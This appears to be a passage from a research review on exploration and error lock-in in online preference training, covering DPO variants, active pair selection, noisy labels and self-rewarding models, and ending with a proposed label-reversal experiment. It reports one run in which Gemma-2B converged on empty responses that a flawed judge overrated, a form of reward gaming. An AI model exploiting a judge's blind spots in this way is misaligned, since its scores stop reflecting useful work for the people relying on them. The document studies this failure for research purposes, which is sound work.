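| Study and test | Online DPO | XPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEB: win rate, Mistral | 78.4% | 79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |
| GEB: win rate, Llama 3 8B | 73.1% | 72.4% | 74.3–75.0% |
| GEB: AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 | 25.7% | – | 24.9–28.3% |
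| GEB: maths, solved at least once in 16 attempts | 56.9% | – | 61.9–62.8% |
| DEPO: win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.5% | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| DEPO: win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| DEPO: AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| DEPO: medium-difficulty coding problems | 14.5% | 15.2% | 18.8% |

Most gains in win rate are between one and three points. GEB helped more in the maths test, where Li and colleagues had removed every training problem that the reference model could solve within two attempts. Exploration should help most when good responses are rare, so this result supports their argument. On ordinary prompts, GEB produced more responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but its wording was hardly more varied. Between 26.9% and 27.4% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 27.0% for online DPO.

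DEPO's closest comparison is POPO, an earlier method whose bonus has the same form but no uncertainty term. DEPO scored higher than POPO by 0.9 points on prompts like those in training, 0.4 on AlpacaEval prompts and 1.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Each score had an error margin of 0.4 to 0.7 points. The lead was larger on medium-difficulty coding problems, where DEPO scored 18.8% and POPO 15.0%.

The effect may be modest partly because DEPO computes the bonus only for pairs already in its data, to avoid generating extra responses. The term containing the bonus pushes up the probability of responses the model has already written. With the paper's settings, a typical pair's bonus is about 0.02, which changes the strength of that push by at most 2%.

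Zhang and colleagues also tested which policy should generate the responses. XPO's theory takes one response in each pair from the reference policy, but DEPO did better when the current policy generated both, with a win rate of 92.5% against 91.7% and a clearly higher average reward. Varying β from 0.1 to 0.01 made little difference. Neither result refutes the theory, because it predicts long delays only when the penalty is weak and the policy almost never gives a particular response, and three rounds of average scores would not reveal such delays.

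### When random pairs do as well

Actively selecting preference pairs does not always improve training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active selection method in online DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges. Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate and took 20.2 times as long per training cycle. In the harmlessness test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs did better for all three models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection.

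This does not contradict the DeepMind result, because the two methods select pairs in almost opposite ways. The active method first picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, but then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, whose outcome the model can often already predict. The DeepMind method picks pairs whose outcome is in dispute.

However, pairs with a large gap in quality can make good training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs from responses by 30 models. Rules that favoured a large predicted difference in quality produced better training data than standard bandit rules, and matched earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. A model may learn more from comparing a good response with a bad one than from comparing two similarly good ones. A method can therefore need fewer labels without being better at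 finding a good response that the learner has wrongly rejected.

### Does any of this show lock-in?

In the nearest example, a single prompt from the 2024 experiment, the simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling at some points wrongly predicted that the second response was better, but its uncertainty range included the right answer, and it later corrected the prediction. A rule that used a single reward estimate with no measure of uncertainty still favoured the second response after 40,000 comparisons.

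Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the recovery to the uncertainty estimates. This is plausible, but one example cannot establish it. They compared the responses that the two methods ended up choosing, so some disagreement was likely from the start. The prompt also came from the test set, so neither method ever requested a label for it. The mistake must have come from generalising from other prompts, and it could have lasted even if the learner avoided nothing.

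Unlucky labels are common in this simulator, which gives the same pair the same label twice only about 62% of the time. But the reward model trains on the latest 3,200 comparisons, so the first labels drop out of its data long before training ends. They can have a lasting effect only through the network's weights or by influencing later comparisons.

Differences between random seeds are another possible sign of lock-in. Oh and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds, and some results varied widely. With Llama-3.2-3B, random pairs and a weak judge, the win rate averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, as it would if two runs were near 96% and one near 29%. Active selection varied much less in that setting, averaging 96.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

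Chance can therefore decide whether a run succeeds, but a new seed changes many things at once, so an unlucky label may not be the cause. Some runs also failed in a way that does not fit the hot stove effect. In one, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. The judge overrated empty responses, so more labels from it would have made the problem worse.

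Studies of noisy labels change the labels directly. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 63.3% to 62.3% when a random 10% of labels were reversed, and to 57.0% when 40% were reversed. When the reversals depended on response length, reversing 10% reduced accuracy to 51.7%. Consistent errors were thus much more harmful than random ones. But the dataset was fixed, so the experiment could not test whether a wrong label affects which comparisons come next.

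### When a model rewards itself

The feedback loop is stronger when a model's own judgements supply its reward. In one common scheme, the model answers a question 16 times and treats the most frequent answer as correct. If nine attempts give the same wrong answer and seven give the right one, the wrong attempts earn 1 and the right ones earn 0, so training makes the wrong answer even more common. If the model was initially equally likely to give either answer, chance determined which one training reinforced.

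In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the rewards in controlled ways. More noise lowered the model's final accuracy, and enough noise made accuracy collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying rewards more closely to the model's own predictions helped when its majority answer was right but amplified the error when that answer was wrong.

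They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths. The table shows its average results on six benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Its own most frequent answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Pooled answers of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Checked against the correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

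Rewarding the most frequent answer improved the model's results on single attempts but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The third row shows Tan and colleagues' remedy, which works partly because a second model is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

Self-rewarding can make an error last, but it does so by overvaluing a wrong answer. The model keeps giving that answer, and each repetition reinforces it. Unlike a diner who overrates a restaurant, the model never receives an outside result that could correct it. The controlled experiment corrupted rewards throughout training, so it does not show how long the effect of a few early errors would last.

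### A direct test

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes a few early preference labels and tracks the effects. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with a simulated judge.

Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same prompts in the same order and the same random seeds. In one copy, they would reverse a few early labels so that they count against one kind of good response, such as answers that ask a clarifying question. After that, they would treat both copies identically. At each round, they would record how often each copy writes such responses, how highly its reward model rates them, and how many new comparisons include them.

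If the learner keeps comparing these responses, the effect of the reversed labels should fade. Suppose the responses truly win 60% of their comparisons. Reversing ten wins in the first 100 lowers the observed share to 50%, but after 1,000 comparisons it will be back to about 59%. Under lock-in, the copy with reversed labels would stop writing these responses, so new comparisons would become rare and the low rating would remain.

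A persistent difference could also come from overfitting. To check this, a third copy would receive the same reversed labels, then train on the comparisons the unaltered copy collected. If only the third copy recovers, the missing comparisons are the cause. If neither the second nor the third recovers, the problem is probably in the network itself.

The experiment would need many repetitions, including pairs of copies that differ only in their random seeds. Even one changed label can alter every later response, so two copies may diverge without any lock-in. Reversing labels to favour a bad response would show whether undervaluation lasts longer than overvaluation. Running the test with and without exploration, at several values of β, would show whether exploration shortens the recovery.
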